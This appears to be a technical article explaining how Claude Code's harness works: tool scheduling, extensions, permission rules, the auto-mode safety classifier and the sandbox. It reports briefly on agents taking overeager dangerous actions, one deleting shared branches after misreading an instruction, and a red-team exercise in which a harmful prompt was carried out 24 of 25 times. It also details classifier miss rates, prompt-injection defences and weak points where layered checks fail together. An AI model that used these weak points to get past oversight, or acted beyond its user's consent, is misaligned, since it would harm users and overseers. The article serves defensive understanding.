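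The prompts now contain fewer instructions. The GPT-5.2 prompt included rules against committing changes and fixing unrelated bugs. The GPT-5.6 prompts contain neither rule, and the word "commit" does not appear in them. Over the same months, Mistral replaced the ban on commits in its coding agent, Mistral Vibe, with instructions for making them. Barbaste and colleagues attribute the change to growing trust in the models. This fits the timing, but they inferred it from the prompts, not from anything the companies told them.

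### A much shorter prompt since July

Since the leak, Anthropic has removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, Shihipar wrote in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026). He reported no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding tests, but didn't name the tests or give scores.

Shihipar's main example is the rule on code comments. In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no comments by default, to keep any exceptions to one short line, and not to create planning documents unless the user wanted them. Shihipar conceded that this was sometimes wrong, since complicated code can need a long explanation. Anthropic accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. VentureBeat had also listed excessive commenting among the weaknesses that the leak exposed. In the new prompt,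 Anthropic asks Claude to write code that reads like the code around it, including in how many comments it has.

Anthropic also found conflicting instructions in records of its own staff's sessions. A single request could contain one instruction to add suitable documentation and another to add no comments, because the system prompt, the project's files and the user's message contained different instructions. Claude usually worked out what the user meant, but resolving the conflict took effort. Anthropic also moved detailed guidance on reviewing code and verifying work out of the system prompt and into skills, sets of instructions that Claude loads only when it needs them. It moved advice on individual tools into the descriptions of those tools.

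Anthropic probably didn't make the cut mainly to save money, since resending cached instructions costs so little. Shihipar attributes it to newer models' better judgement and says that rules and examples can hold these models back. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, he describes three stages: early models needed short prompts with many examples, the prompts grew as models became better at following them, and now they are shrinking again. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found a small sign of this before the leak. The main prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Sonnet 4.5 arrived, apparently in part because the new model no longer needed some of the corrections.

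The main system prompt is only part of the text that Anthropic writes for Claude. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a catalogue extracted from each published version of the program, listed 515 pieces in June, many of which the harness uses only in particular circumstances. They include tool descriptions, reference material and complete prompts for side tasks, such as summarising a conversation (1,201 tokens) and titling a session (314 tokens). The count rose from 350 that month because Piebald widened its coverage, so the increase doesn't show that Anthropic was writing more.

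## Tools, their scheduling and extensions

Claude can act on the user's machine only through tool calls, so its list of tools sets the limits of what it can do. In the leaked snapshot, every tool followed the same template. Here is a simplified version of the one that edits files:

```
tool Edit:
    description = "Replaces text in a file"
    input = { file: text, old: text, new: text }
    checkPermission(input):
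        apply the user's rules to this file
    isConcurrencySafe(input):
        return false
    call(input):
        if old does not occur exactly once in file:
            return an error
        replace old with new in file
```

The model receives only a tool's name, description and input schema, which lists the arguments of a call and their types. The harness rejects calls that don't fit the schema, checks permission, and reads the concurrency label to decide whether the call can run alongside others. Then it runs `call`, which carries out the tool's action.

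*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* describes several other features of the tools. Each tool can validate its own input, which stops Claude from opening `/dev/zero`, a special file that never ends. Each also has a maximum result size. If a test run prints more than that, the harness saves the output to a temporary file and gives Claude a preview. Another setting determines whether pressing Ctrl+C kills the tool or lets it finish.

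The buildTool() function fills in any settings a tool's developer leaves out. It sets a missing concurrency label to false, so a tool without the label runs slower than it needs to. If the default were true, a missing label could let two tools write to the same file at once.

### The main built-in tools

Most coding work needs only a few of the tools:

- Bash runs shell commands, and PowerShell does the same on Windows.
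- Read, Edit and Write open, change and create files.
- Glob finds files by name, and Grep searches the text inside them.
- WebSearch and WebFetch look things up online.
- TodoWrite keeps a list of the steps in a task.
- Skill loads a set of instructions, and Agent starts a subagent.

Bash could do nearly all of this alone, as it does in Mini-SWE-Agent, though separate tools give the harness more information about each call. A Read call can't change anything, but the harness has to analyse the text of a shell command, which might do almost anything.

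The Edit tool accepts only an exact match that occurs once in the file. If Claude gets a space wrong, or the text appears more than once, the edit fails and Claude has to try again. Other harnesses allow looser matches. OpenCode tries an exact match first and then eight other kinds, and Gemini CLI uses a model to repair an edit that doesn't match. Loose matching saves a retry when it works, but it can also change the wrong lines.

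Barbaste and colleagues see a trend towards strict matching as models improve. Their main evidence is Mistral Vibe, which replaced its older editing tool with one that requires exact matches between April and July. However, their own footnote weakens this example, because the older tool never applied approximate matches and used them only to make error messages more helpful.

Grep searches for literal text and patterns. None of the eleven harnesses in that study searches code with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a program find passages with a similar meaning. Barbaste and colleagues argue that an index of embeddings goes out of date whenever the code changes, and that code has exact names and file paths to search for. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test whether embeddings would help Claude Code find the right file sooner.

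### How the harness assembles the tool list

A function named assembleToolPool() builds the list of tools that a session can use. Liu and colleagues divide its work into five steps:

1. Collect the built-in tools: the 19 unconditional ones and whichever of the 35 conditional ones apply to the session. Some of the 35 are only for Anthropic's own staff.
2. Filter by mode. The stripped-down mode keeps only Bash, Read and Edit, and each remaining tool can report that it is unavailable.
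3. Remove any tool that the user's rules prohibit entirely, so that Claude doesn't waste calls on it.
4. Add the tools from connected MCP servers, after applying the same prohibitions to them.
5. Remove duplicates. If an outside tool has the same name as a built-in one, the built-in tool wins.

Some common tools, such as Glob and Grep, are conditional. Some builds of the program already contain other search software, so they leave these two out.

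The order of the tool list matters because the prompt cache can be reused only up to the first change. *Claude Code Exposed* quotes the code that sorts the built-in tools alphabetically, then sorts the outside tools separately and puts them after the built-in ones. If the harness sorted everything together, connecting a tool named `mcp__database__query` would insert it between Glob and Read, and the server would have to reprocess Read and everything after it. According to a comment in the code, Anthropic's server ends a cached stretch after the last built-in tool, so keeping those tools together keeps that stretch reusable.

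The tool list can also change during a request. The harness refreshes the tools from MCP servers after each round of tool calls, so if a server connects halfway through a login repair, the model can still use its tools.

### Deferred loading

Tool descriptions take up space in every call to the model, even if Claude never uses the tools. Deferred loading reduces this by giving Claude the full definitions of core tools but only the names of the others, which developers mark with a setting called `shouldDefer`.

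Suppose the login test fails because of a bad database record, and the user has connected a database server. Claude sees the name `mcp__database__query` but not the arguments the tool needs. It calls the ToolSearch tool with keywords or the exact name, and the harness returns the full definition. Claude can then query the database in its next reply. The search adds a round and works only if Claude guesses from the name that the tool might help.

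Barbaste and colleagues report that deferring tools cuts Claude Code's initial prompt by about 40%. They don't explain how they got the figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. The reduction would also vary between users, because the harness decides whether to defer tools at each request, and users connect different numbers of outside tools.

Even if the figure is right, the benefit for someone with few outside tools is modest. If the prompt would otherwise be 20,000 tokens long, deferral saves 8,000. That is 4% of a 200,000-token context window and 0.8% of a million-token one. Deferral also saves little money, since the harness would mostly read those 8,000 tokens from the cache at a low price.

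The case for deferring tools is stronger for users who connect several large MCP servers, each with dozens of tools. Hermes loads outside tools normally until their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window, then replaces those definitions with three tools for searching, describing and calling the outside tools. OpenAI's Codex CLI defers MCP tools by default and ranks the search results with BM25, a standard formula for text search. Barbaste and colleagues recommend deferral for any agent with more than about 15 tools.

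### Which calls run together

A single reply from Claude can contain several tool calls. The harness goes through them in order and groups neighbouring calls labelled "safe" into a batch whose calls run in parallel. Every other call gets its own batch. Read, Grep, Glob and WebSearch are safe, while tools that change files are not.

Suppose Claude's reply in the login repair contains five calls: read the test file, search for the login function, edit the login code, read a settings file and run `npm test`. The harness makes four batches:

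| Batch | Calls | How they run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the test file, search for the login function | Together |
| 2 | Edit the login code | Alone |
| 3 | Read the settings file | Alone, because its neighbours are unsafe |
| 4 | Run `npm test` | Alone |

If the test run takes ten seconds and each other call takes one, the five calls take 13 seconds instead of 14. Moving the second read into the first batch would save another second, but the harness keeps Claude's order. This is cautious, because Claude may have placed a read after an edit to see the result.

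Running tool calls in parallel helps much more when Claude is exploring unfamiliar code. When run in parallel, ten consecutive one-second reads take one second instead of ten. At most ten calls can run at once, so an eleventh waits for one to finish.

### Starting before the reply is finished

The harness normally starts even earlier than this. Claude's reply arrives piece by piece, and a component named StreamingToolExecutor starts each call as soon as that call is complete. In the example, it can open the test file while Claude is still writing the search. (The code that sorts a finished reply into batches is a fallback.)

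The executor uses the same labels. It lets a call start if nothing else is running, or if that call and all the running ones are safe. This rule alone would let the second read start before an edit that was still waiting, so the executor presumably also keeps the queue in order.

Parallel calls can finish in any order, but the harness returns their results in the order Claude requested them. If Claude requests a read and then a search, and the search finishes first, the harness holds the search result until the read is done.

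PASTE, a research system that Liu and colleagues mention for comparison, starts tools even earlier, by predicting which ones the model will call next and running them before it does. Wrong predictions waste work, which Claude Code avoids by running only the calls Claude has made.

Starting tool calls before a reply is finished is risky because an edit may already have changed a file when the harness discards the reply to switch to the fallback model. Discarding the reply doesn't undo the edit. Pi, the minimal open-source agent, is stricter about incomplete replies and runs none of the tool calls in a reply that hits its length limit, because a call with missing text can still look valid.

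When a shell command fails, the executor immediately stops the other processes it started from the same reply. Liu and colleagues report this only for shell errors, while *Claude Code Exposed* reports that an error in any tool call cancels the others. The narrower version is more plausible because a failed command often makes the next one pointless, while a search is still worth finishing if another tool can't find a file.

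Liu et al. and *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* both describe shell commands as running one at a time. If they always did, a failing command would have no other running commands to stop. The likely explanation for this discrepancy is that the concurrency label is a function whose result can depend on the particular call. It could return true for `git status`, which only displays information, and false for `npm install`. The executor also stores a separate result for each queued call, which fits this explanation.

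If the user interrupts, the harness cancels the running calls and gives Claude a substitute result, "Interrupted by user", for each call still in the queue, so every call in the conversation still has a result.

### Finer control in OpenHands and Gemini CLI

Claude Code's label has only two values, so an edit to one file delays a read of another. In OpenHands, each tool declares the resources it uses, such as a file, a terminal session or a browser, and a call waits only if another call is using the same resource. OpenHands could therefore read the settings file while it edits the login code.

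Locks like these work only if each tool declares everything it uses. `npm test` reads the login code as it runs. If the shell tool declared only its terminal session, the test could start before the edit had finished and fail on a bug the edit was about to fix. Claude Code avoids this by making the test wait. OpenHands also avoids it by default, but only because its standard limit is one call at a time, so the locks have no effect unless someone raises the limit.

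Gemini CLI gives the model some control over the order of tool calls. It always runs file edits one at a time, and it adds an optional setting named `wait_for_previous` to the input schema of every tool. The model can use this to delay any call until the earlier ones have finished. This makes sense because the model can often identify dependencies that the harness can't detect, such as a test that needs a package from the previous command. But Barbaste and colleagues don't list shell commands among the tools that always run in sequence, so `npm install` and `npm test` might run at the same time if the model omitted the setting.

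Claude Code runs edits one at a time, while Pi and Hermes let edits run together if they affect different files. Barbaste and colleagues didn't time any of these schedulers, but Pi's and Hermes's should help most when a reply contains many edits to separate files.

### Four ways to extend Claude Code

Users can add to the harness in four main ways. Liu and colleagues compare them by what they add and how much of the context window they use:

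| Mechanism | What it adds | Context used |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | New tools that Claude can call | High: a definition for every tool |
| Skill | Instructions for a kind of task | Low: a short description until Claude loads the rest |
| Hook | Code that runs at a fixed point | None, unless the hook adds text |
| Plugin | A package of any of the above | Depends on the contents |

An MCP server is a separate program, on the user's machine or elsewhere, that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol. It might let Claude query a database or open a ticket in an issue tracker. The harness applies the same permission checks, size limits and scheduling to these tools as to its own. It also strips invisible and control characters from their output, so that a malicious server can't use them to tamper with the user's terminal. The "high" rating for context is based on loading every tool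 definition in full, and deferred loading reduces context use considerably.

A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which holds instructions in plain language, and sometimes scripts. Claude first sees only the skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, Claude calls the Skill tool, and the harness adds the full instructions to the conversation. A skill can also list the files it applies to, so that it becomes active only when Claude works on them.

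Hooks run when particular events occur. The leaked code defines 27 such events, including the start of a session and the moments before and after a tool call. A hook that runs before a call can also block it. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes hooks as shell commands that give predictable control because they don't rely on the model to decide whether to act. Their timing is predictable, but their results can be less so, because hooks in the leaked code can put a question to a model or start an agent to verify something, as well as run shell commands and contact web addresses.

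Plugins distribute the other three, along with slash commands, agent definitions and settings. Hereiz and colleagues studied 8,351 Claude Code plugins and found that 34.4% combined different types of component. The rest mainly make it convenient to install one type. Combining components creates some upkeep, especially within skills. When developers changed a skill's script and its written instructions together, the two changes were functionally linked 78% of the time. If someone renames an option in the script but not in the instructions, Claude will keep using the old name.

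Skills and MCP overlap more than the table implies, because a skill can include instructions for using an ordinary command-line program through Bash. Pi's developers consider this sufficient and reject MCP altogether. It works well if a suitable program exists and Claude is allowed to run shell commands. An MCP server is more useful when the service has no such program, or when the user wants to permit one narrow action, such as reading tickets, without giving Claude shell access.

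### Enforcing a code formatter

To see how the four differ, suppose a team wants every file Claude edits to follow its layout rules, and already has a formatter, a program that rewrites code to fit those rules.

An MCP server could offer the formatter as a tool, but Claude would have to remember to call it after every edit, and the tool's definition would take up context. Claude can already run the formatter through Bash, so the server would add almost nothing.

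A skill could tell Claude to run the formatter after each edit. The skill would take a few minutes to write and use little context, but Claude could fail to load it or stop following it during a long task. Skills are better for conventions that need judgement, such as how to name a function or when to split a file.

A hook fits the requirement best. The team sets it to run the formatter after every use of Edit or Write, and the harness then does so without relying on Claude to call it. Hereiz and colleagues describe a similar hook that runs a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) after Claude edits a file. The linter's output enters the context only if the check fails. Once the hook works, the team can put it in a plugin so that everyone installs the same version.

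This example is also the best argument for having several mechanisms. Liu and colleagues note that some agent frameworks let users add only tools, which gives users less to learn. But formatting there would happen only when the model chose to do it.

The hook has two weaknesses. The first arises because Edit requires an exact match. If the formatter changes the quotation marks in a line Claude has just written, the version in Claude's context is out of date, and Claude's next edit there may fail. The harness issues a built-in tool's result before the hook runs, so the result can't include the reformatting. The hook can add a short instruction to read the file again, which uses a few tokens.

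The second is that Claude can also change files through Bash, for example with a command that replaces a word throughout the project. A hook attached only to Edit and Write would miss those changes. The team could catch them with another hook that runs the formatter on every changed file when Claude tries to finish.

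## Permission rules, automatic approval and sandboxing

Suppose the team with the formatter also wants to stop Claude from pushing code to a shared repository. It can do so in three ways:

- Guidance: the team writes "never push" in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the harness passes to Claude. Claude will usually comply, but it can fail to.
- Authorization: the team adds a rule that refuses the command. The harness checks the rule before it runs anything, whatever Claude intended.
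- Isolation: the team runs Claude's commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network addresses they can reach. If the repository's address is out of reach, a push fails even after the harness has approved it.

Anthropic says in its documentation that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Teams still need to give the model guidance, because no program can reliably check whether it has followed an instruction such as "leave unrelated code alone".

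A permission rule checks only the text of a request, so a rule that allows `npm test` allows it whatever the tests do. A sandbox restricts the tests while they run, but it treats a harmful change to the login code the same as a useful one.

### Permission modes

A permission mode sets what the harness does with a request when no rule settles it. Liu and colleagues found seven modes in the leaked snapshot:

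| Mode | What happens when no rule matches |
|---|---|
| `plan` | Claude explores and writes a plan, and starts work only after the user approves it |
| `default` | The harness asks the user before most actions |
| `acceptEdits` | The harness accepts file edits and a few file commands in the working directory, and asks about other shell commands |
| `auto` | A second model call, the classifier, judges risky actions |
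| `dontAsk` | The harness never asks, and refuses anything that would need approval |
| `bypassPermissions` | The harness skips most questions but keeps a few safety checks |
| `bubble` | The harness sends a subagent's permission questions to the user's main terminal |

Five of these were open to every user. Auto mode depended on a feature flag, and `bubble` was only for the harness's internal use.

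Anthropic has since changed the starting mode. In the snapshot, the harness prompted the user by default to decide on unrecognised actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, since version 2.1.283 new sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode unless a setting or an organisation's policy prevents it, so in most new sessions a second model now decides on those actions. The `default` mode now appears as "Manual" in the interface.

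### Deny-first rules

Users and companies can write three kinds of rule. A deny rule refuses a request, an ask rule prompts the user to decide, and an allow rule lets the request through. The harness checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a deny rule overrides even a more specific allow rule.

Suppose the team has written two rules, in which `*` stands for any further text:

```
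deny:  Bash(git push *)
allow: Bash(npm test *)
```

During the login repair, in Manual mode, Claude makes three ordinary requests:

| Request | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | Deny | The harness refuses |
| `npm test` | Allow | The command runs without a question |
| `npm install` | None | The harness asks the user |

Only the third request's outcome depends on which of the four modes is active. The harness would refuse it in `dontAsk` mode and run it in `bypassPermissions` mode. In auto mode the classifier would decide, and by default it lets Claude install packages that the project already lists.

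If the team later adds a deny rule for `Bash(npm *)`, the tests stop running as well, despite the allow rule. Many people would expect the narrower rule to win, and a system that worked that way would let the team forbid everything in npm except tests. Deny-first rules can't express that exception. Their advantage is that someone who writes a prohibition doesn't have to hunt for permissions that might defeat it. Those permissions could be in the company's settings, the user's or the project's, and a denial in any of these holds against a permission in any other. (There is now one exception. A mod, a kind of extension that can answer permission checks, may overrule a deny rule if the machine has no company-managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.)

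The harness also applies allow rules more strictly than deny rules when it matches them to a request. If Claude asks to run `npm test && git push`, the harness splits the line into two commands. It refuses the whole line if either command is forbidden, and runs the line without asking the user only if both are approved. Similarly, deny rules in a project's settings apply immediately, but allow rules apply only after the user says they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws that let some project settings take effect before the user had done so, and it fixed them by delaying the harness's use of those settings.

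These rules match text, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program. It recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

### From request to execution

In the leaked snapshot, Claude's request to run `npm install` went through up to five stages:

1. Pre-filtering. The harness has already removed any tools that the rules prohibit entirely. The team's deny rule covers only some uses of Bash, so Bash stays.
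2. Hooks. A hook that runs before the tool call can refuse it, require the user's confirmation or change its input. If a hook approves the call, the deny rules still apply.
3. Rules. The harness looks for a matching deny, ask or allow rule, and here finds none.
4. Permission handler. A function in useCanUseTool.tsx chooses how to settle the open question.
5. Sandbox. If the sandbox is on and the command is not exempt, the approved command runs inside it.

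The permission handler has four branches. Two are for sessions with several agents working together. A third, controlled by a flag, starts classifying a shell command early and approves it if a confident verdict arrives within a time limit. The fourth shows the user a dialog. In an ordinary session, the dialog can appear while hooks are still running, so the user doesn't have to wait for a slow hook, and a hook may resolve the request before the user responds.

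A refusal from a rule or the classifier doesn't normally end the agent loop. The harness returns the reason to Claude as the result of the call, and Claude can try something else. After the refused push, for example, it might report that the repair is ready and leave the push to the user. In the current version, the loop also continues if the user answers "No" with a comment, which Claude receives as the reason, but a plain "No" in the main conversation stops the turn.

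### Why approvals expire with the session

When a user resumes a session or forks it (continues a separate copy), the harness restores the conversation but not the permissions the user granted only for that session.

The likely reason is that an approval is a judgement about a particular situation. A user who accepts all file edits on Monday, while watching the login repair, might resume the session on Thursday, when the folder contains different code and they are paying less attention. The harness can rebuild the messages from its records, but it can't determine whether the user would still make the same decision. Leaving out the permissions also prevents the conversation file itself from authorising actions. Liu and colleagues count this omission as one of the harness's safety layers.

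This means the user has to answer some questions again. The inconvenience is limited because some approvals outlast the session. In the current version, if the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the harness saves a permanent rule in the project's local settings. The equivalent approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts don't protect users who have stopped reading them. At launch, Claude Code read files freely but asked before writing, running commands or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each, and they approved about 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

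A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too. An experiment in the later post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

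The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers working on their own files might do better. But the low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they stayed the same throughout the session.

Many users were already avoiding permission prompts, so the strict default did little for them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, often one broad enough to permit almost anything, and 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

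### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise run Claude Code without permission checks. It launched the mode as a research preview on the Team plan, according to its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- The harness immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching, along with whatever the user's own rules allow.
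- It also allows file edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.
- It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one permitting every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier. The harness restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in effect during auto mode.

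The classifier is a second model, Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now usually Sonnet 5. It reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. The harness removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes tool results because they may contain prompt injections (instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page for the agent to follow).

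In the login repair, the classifier would receive the request to fix the test, the commands Claude had run and the proposed `npm install`, but not the error message that led Claude to propose it. Without tool results, if Claude tries to cancel a job by name, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in some output or guessed it. When Anthropic tested the classifier with Claude's messages and the tool results included, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

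Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. It now also reads CLAUDE.md. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for prompt injections and adds a warning for Claude when it finds something suspicious.

At launch, the classifier's instructions listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and skipping review. They also set a strict test for consent. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches from a shared repository, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. An agent at Anthropic once deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction.

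The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first blocks the action, so most actions need only the quick check. In the second stage, the same model receives the same text but reasons about the action before deciding. This takes less compute than it might seem to, because the model can read nearly all of its input from the prompt cache.

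If the classifier refuses an action, Claude gets a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. When a script runs Claude with no user to ask, the harness originally ended the run at that point. Now the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

A user can also state limits in the conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes, but the limit can disappear if the harness later removes the message to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that needs a guarantee.

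### The error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms, where the classifier blocks a harmless action, and misses, where it lets a dangerous one through. It used a different set of actions for each column:

| | False alarms: 10,000 real tool calls | Misses: 52 real overeager actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

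The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would block about 850, and the second would clear about 810 of those. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent would rarely stop without good reason.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from calls made by Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and habits may differ from customers'. Anthropic doesn't say whether the sample included the reads and edits that never reach the classifier. If it did, the rate for commands the classifier checks would be higher. If each call independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one, so it matters that Claude can continue after a refusal.

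Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because Claude had really tried to take the 52 actions while working for Anthropic's staff. It is also the least precise number in the table. With about nine misses in 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

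Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would do without auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who would skip permission checks, and arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. The tester experiment suggests the second group is small. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work, and because a model graded the sessions. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each group.

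Outside tests have used harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions in tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. The company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project. The chance that an ordinary session goes wrong also depends on how often Claude attempts something dangerous, so none of these rates measures it alone.

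### The sandbox

The sandbox also reduces approval fatigue, but by limiting the damage a command can do, so fewer commands need a decision. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced it, explains why the limits have to cover both files and the network. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could read secret keys and send them away. It could also alter the system to escape the network restrictions if its file access were unlimited.

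Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the default limits:

- Commands can read most of the computer, apart from folders that the user or the system has excluded.
- They can write only inside the working directory.
- They can reach only approved internet domains, through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each connection.

The operating system enforces the file limits on every program that a command starts, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If a faulty test in the login project tried to delete the user's photos, the operating system would stop it, even though the harness had approved `npm test`.

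The sandbox has two modes. In regular mode, commands trigger the usual permission prompts. In auto-allow mode, commands inside the sandbox normally run without a prompt, although deny rules still apply. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% but doesn't describe how it measured this.

These limits apply to shell commands but not to the built-in Read, Edit and Write tools, which depend on permission rules. Users have to turn the sandbox on. If it can't start, for example because a required package is missing, the harness shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has chosen to make that an error. By default, Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which goes through the normal permission checks. The proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic suggests a custom proxy for users who need stricter control.

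Isolation is most valuable when the other checks would let a harmful action through. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes is little help when the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

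### Do the layers fail independently?

Liu and colleagues count seven safety layers in the snapshot: pre-filtering, deny-first rules, permission modes, the classifier, the sandbox, hooks and the expiry of session permissions. The argument for having several is that a harmful action has to get past every layer that applies to it. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of those actions will get past both, but the figure stays at 10% if the checks always miss the same ones.

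The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment. If the classifier and the testers failed independently, the testers would have refused about 13.6% of those, or 16 commands, but they refused only six. These commands therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, and adding a human check would have caught fewer of them than the separate error rates imply.

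Layers that share parts of the program can fail together more seriously. The deny rules, the allow rules and the list of harmless commands all rely on the harness to interpret shell commands, so if it misinterprets one, all of them can give the wrong answer. Time limits can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues report that when the harness skipped its detailed checks on very long commands, it asked the user one general question instead. That left the decision to users, who approve more than nine requests in ten.

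A shared parser is less dangerous if the harness stops when it can't tell what a command will do. In Manual mode, the current version asks for approval when it can't fully interpret a command. If it can't rule out that a command would delete something critical, such as the user's home directory, it asks or refuses by default even in `bypassPermissions` mode. In auto mode, if the user doesn't answer a terminal prompt about such a deletion within two minutes, the harness refuses the command. Refusing is safer than asking a question that a tired user can approve by reflex, though it will sometimes block a harmless command in an unattended session.

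Some layers also replace others. Auto-allow mode skips most permission prompts for shell commands because it relies on the sandbox, so a weakness in the sandbox matters more than it would if the user were still checking. In auto mode, the classifier also decides which internet addresses the sandbox opens for a command, so one wrong decision can weaken both layers.

Some requests also go through fewer layers than others. A shell command in auto mode can go through the rules, hooks, classifier and sandbox, but an ordinary edit inside the project goes through only the rules and hooks. The harness approves such edits without the classifier, and the sandbox doesn't cover them. To partly compensate, the harness in auto mode sends edits to a list of protected files, including Claude's own settings and the project's version history, to the classifier.

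The sandbox's file limits are probably the most independent layer, because the operating system enforces them without interpreting the command or the user's wishes. For the login repair, turning on the sandbox would therefore add more protection than another rule about the text of shell commands.

### Codex and agents in containers

Barbaste and colleagues describe the safety system of OpenAI's Codex CLI as the most extensive of the eleven they studied, with policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms. Claude Code has all three kinds of protection too, but its sandbox supports Windows only through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

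Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code and Codex. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With Codex's automatic reviewer on, 5.83% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

Most of that difference comes from the models, not the harnesses. Without permission checks, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. Codex's reviewer prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI has released a newer version of its reviewer since the test.

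OpenHands and SWE-Agent, a research agent that fixes software bugs, rely on containers instead of judging each action. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs. In the login repair, it would limit the agent's file edits and shell commands, so the harness would need the developer's approval for them less often. But a container starts without the developer's databases, logged-in accounts and other tools. If the developer gives the agent access to them, the container no longer protects them.

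Anthropic uses stronger isolation in products for less technical users. In the claude.ai app, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) because Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork users to judge shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox starts faster and gives Claude access to the developer's normal tools, but a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it.

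Cowork's first version avoided that weakness by running the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where no outside process could grant exceptions. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem. Anthropic also fixed a flaw that let data leave the virtual machine despite its network limits, by adding a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials.

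Aider depends mainly on version control, which lets the user undo the agent's edits but not its other actions.

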